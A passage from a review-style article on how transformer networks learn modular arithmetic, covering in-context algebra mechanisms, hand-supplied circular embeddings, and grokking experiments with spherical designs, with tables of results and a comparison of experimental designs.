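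Furuta and colleagues froze random embeddings and trained the rest of the network, which still generalised. Zhong and Andreas found that a network with random embeddings and random inner layers did not generalise. Together, these results suggest that a network needs trained weights somewhere before its nonlinear steps, but those weights need not be the token embeddings.

### Tokens whose meaning changes

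A token's embedding can't store which number the token stands for if that number changes with every sequence. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) used such a task to study what a transformer does without informative embeddings. Each training sequence contained 200 facts from one or more small groups, written with 16 tokens that received new meanings every time. A four-layer transformer learned to complete unseen facts with nearly perfect accuracy, and it also worked on eight-element groups that were not in its training data.

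Suppose that in one sequence, k, m and t stand for 0, 1 and 2 modulo 3. The facts "mk = m" and "mm = t" have appeared, and the question is "mt =". Todd and colleagues identified three ways of answering such questions:

- Copying repeats an earlier answer. If "mt = k" has appeared, the answer is k. The network also copies from "tm = k", which works whenever the order of the two elements doesn't matter.
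- Identity recognition uses the fact "mk = m", which shows that k leaves other elements unchanged. It would answer "tk =" with t.
- Cancellation relies on the rule that multiplying m by different elements gives different results. The facts "mk = m" and "mm = t" use up m and t, so "mt" has to be k.

None of these requires knowing that m stands for 1 or placing the tokens on a circle.

Todd and colleagues wrote a program for each method and measured the share of questions it could solve, averaged over sequences of different lengths. When copying was impossible, identity recognition solved 28.7 percent and cancellation another 39.1 percent. Combining several facts through the associative law could solve a further 16.9 percent, but the transformer was only about 60 percent accurate on questions that required it. Because the transformer may not use every method that would work, Todd and colleagues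 also intervened in the network to see which ones it uses.

To study copying, researchers moved the output of one attention head at a time from a sequence where copying was possible into one where it wasn't. One head raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head raised it by more than 0.08. In groups where order matters, this head still promoted answers from reversed facts, even though those answers were often wrong.

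PCA of the last attention layer's output found a direction that separates questions containing the identity element from those that don't. Moving the outputs for questions without the identity along this direction made the network answer with one of the question's two tokens 99.2 percent of the time. When Todd and colleagues also inserted a false fact that presented the token on the left as the identity, the network chose the token on the right in 96.1 percent of cases. So the network does use geometric structure in a later layer, where it represents a property of the question rather than the value of a token.

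One experiment tested cancellation by training a 16-dimensional subspace to carry the set of possible answers from one sequence to another. Replacing the subspace's contents produced the expected answer 99.8 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence than finding a direction first and then testing it, because the subspace was optimised to produce this effect. Quasigroups, in which the associative law can fail but cancellation still works, provide further support. The network answered at most about half of all quasigroup questions correctly, but after seeing about 50 facts it got nearly all of those that cancellation alone could settle right.

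Because the tokens change meaning, their embeddings can't contain a useful circle, but a later layer could in principle build one from the facts. He and colleagues' four-layer network built rings in a later layer even though its embeddings had no visible order, but each token in their task always stood for the same number. Todd and colleagues' evidence against such rings is indirect. The methods they examined cover nearly all the questions their network answers correctly, which leaves little for a circle to explain.

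### Supplying the circle by hand

If circles help a network add, giving it a circle from the start should make learning easier. Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, trained four-layer transformers to add many numbers modulo q. They compared ordinary token embeddings with angular embeddings, which place the number x on a circle at angle 2πx/q and then apply a trained linear layer. The network also outputs a point, and the answer is the number whose angle is closest to that point's angle.

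Kikuchi and colleagues made training easier in two ways. An earlier method includes extra zeros in the training sums. Their own method sometimes trains the model to give the answer modulo a multiple of q, so the total wraps round less often. The table gives the percentage of exact answers after training on a million examples.

| Numbers added | Modulus q | Extra zeros, tokens | Extra zeros, angles | Larger modulus, tokens | Larger modulus, angles |
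|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 97 | 1.1 | 92.6 | 81.9 | 99.9 |
| 16 | 257 | 0.4 | 63.8 | 21.7 | 99.4 |
| 32 | 97 | 1.0 | 81.1 | 62.2 | 99.6 |
| 32 | 257 | 0.3 | 44.9 | 12.6 | 88.5 |

The gains are large, but some of them may not come from the input circle, because the angular networks also have a different output and loss. When a network predicts an angle, a near miss is penalised less than a large error, which isn't the case for a classifier with one logit per answer. Testing angular inputs with ordinary logits would separate the effect of the input from that of the output and loss.

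A hand-made circle places neighbouring numbers close together, only 1.4° apart for a modulus of 257. In the condition with 16 numbers and extra zeros, the network's answer was exact in 63.8 percent of cases and within 5 percent of the modulus in 92.1 percent. With a modulus of 974,269, it was within 5 percent in 93.2 percent of cases. The network therefore learns the approximate angle about equally well for both moduli, and precision limits its exact answers. Networks that learn their own embeddings can avoid this problem because they usually keep several frequencies, which separate neighbouring numbers more clearly.

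In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113, starting from either random embeddings or waves at a few chosen frequencies. Some of their comparisons changed only these starting embeddings and kept the usual output. They counted a run as successful if its accuracy on unseen pairs passed 95 percent within 50,000 epochs. Some networks had a spherical design, which keeps hidden vectors at length 1, normalises the output weights and multiplies the logits by 10.

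| Starting embeddings | Design | Weight decay | Successful runs | Average epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | Yes | 2 of 10 | 44,100 |
| Waves | Ordinary | Yes | 8 of 10 | 28,550 |
| Waves | Ordinary | No | 0 of 10 | – |
| Random | Spherical | No | 10 of 10 | 1,240 |
| Waves | Spherical | No | 10 of 10 | 720 |

The waves helped in both designs, but the spherical design made a much larger difference. The choice of frequencies hardly mattered, since all five random sets succeeded in every run and took 760 to 880 epochs on average.

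Results on other tasks are harder to explain if the circle's order is what helps. The spherical networks that started from waves succeeded in all ten runs on multiplication, which needs the numbers in a different order, but in only one of ten on subtraction, which uses the same order as addition. Hampton and colleagues did not run matching networks without the waves on these tasks, so the effect of the starting shape there is unknown.

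Their embeddings also had an effective dimension of about 80 after 50,000 epochs, compared with 23 in ordinary networks. Fast generalisation therefore doesn't require the collapse in effective dimension that Liu and colleagues observed.

Xu and colleagues' network generalised without delay when given cosines and sines, and they also tested other inputs. Binary digits, which contain no circle of period 113, also gave steady progress on addition, but performance on multiplication still jumped suddenly. With general-purpose number embeddings from an OpenAI text model, the delay remained. Any waves in those embeddings probably follow decimal digits, which don't wrap round at 113.

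Embeddings from another network can also help, even if that network has only partly solved the task. Xu and colleagues trained a small model until it generalised partially, then used its embeddings to initialise a larger one, which generalised with almost no delay. A training signal that does not specify a circle can help too. In *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), training a transformer to represent a + b and b + a similarly led to generalisation in all 15 runs, at a median of 2.7 times the usual speed.

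### Comparing the designs

These experiments answer different questions, and a result from one does not settle another.

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Change the text, tokeniser or base | What a shape needs in order to form | Whether later layers use it |
| Freeze the inner layers | Whether the inner layers have to learn | Whether ordinary training finds the same solution |
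| Change token meanings in every sequence | What a network does when embeddings can't store the answer | What it does when they can |
| Supply a circle | Whether the shape makes learning easier | Whether a network would find and use that shape by itself |

The last design would be more informative with a control that places the tokens on the same circle in random order. If the network learned just as quickly with the random order, the benefit would come from having few dimensions or a convenient scale rather than from an order that respects addition.

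Fu and colleagues used probes to show that remainders are easy to read from the embeddings of their transformer language model and hard to read from those of their LSTM, but they did not intervene on either model. Removing the period-10 directions from both sets of embeddings and then testing the models on arithmetic would show whether either model relies on those directions.
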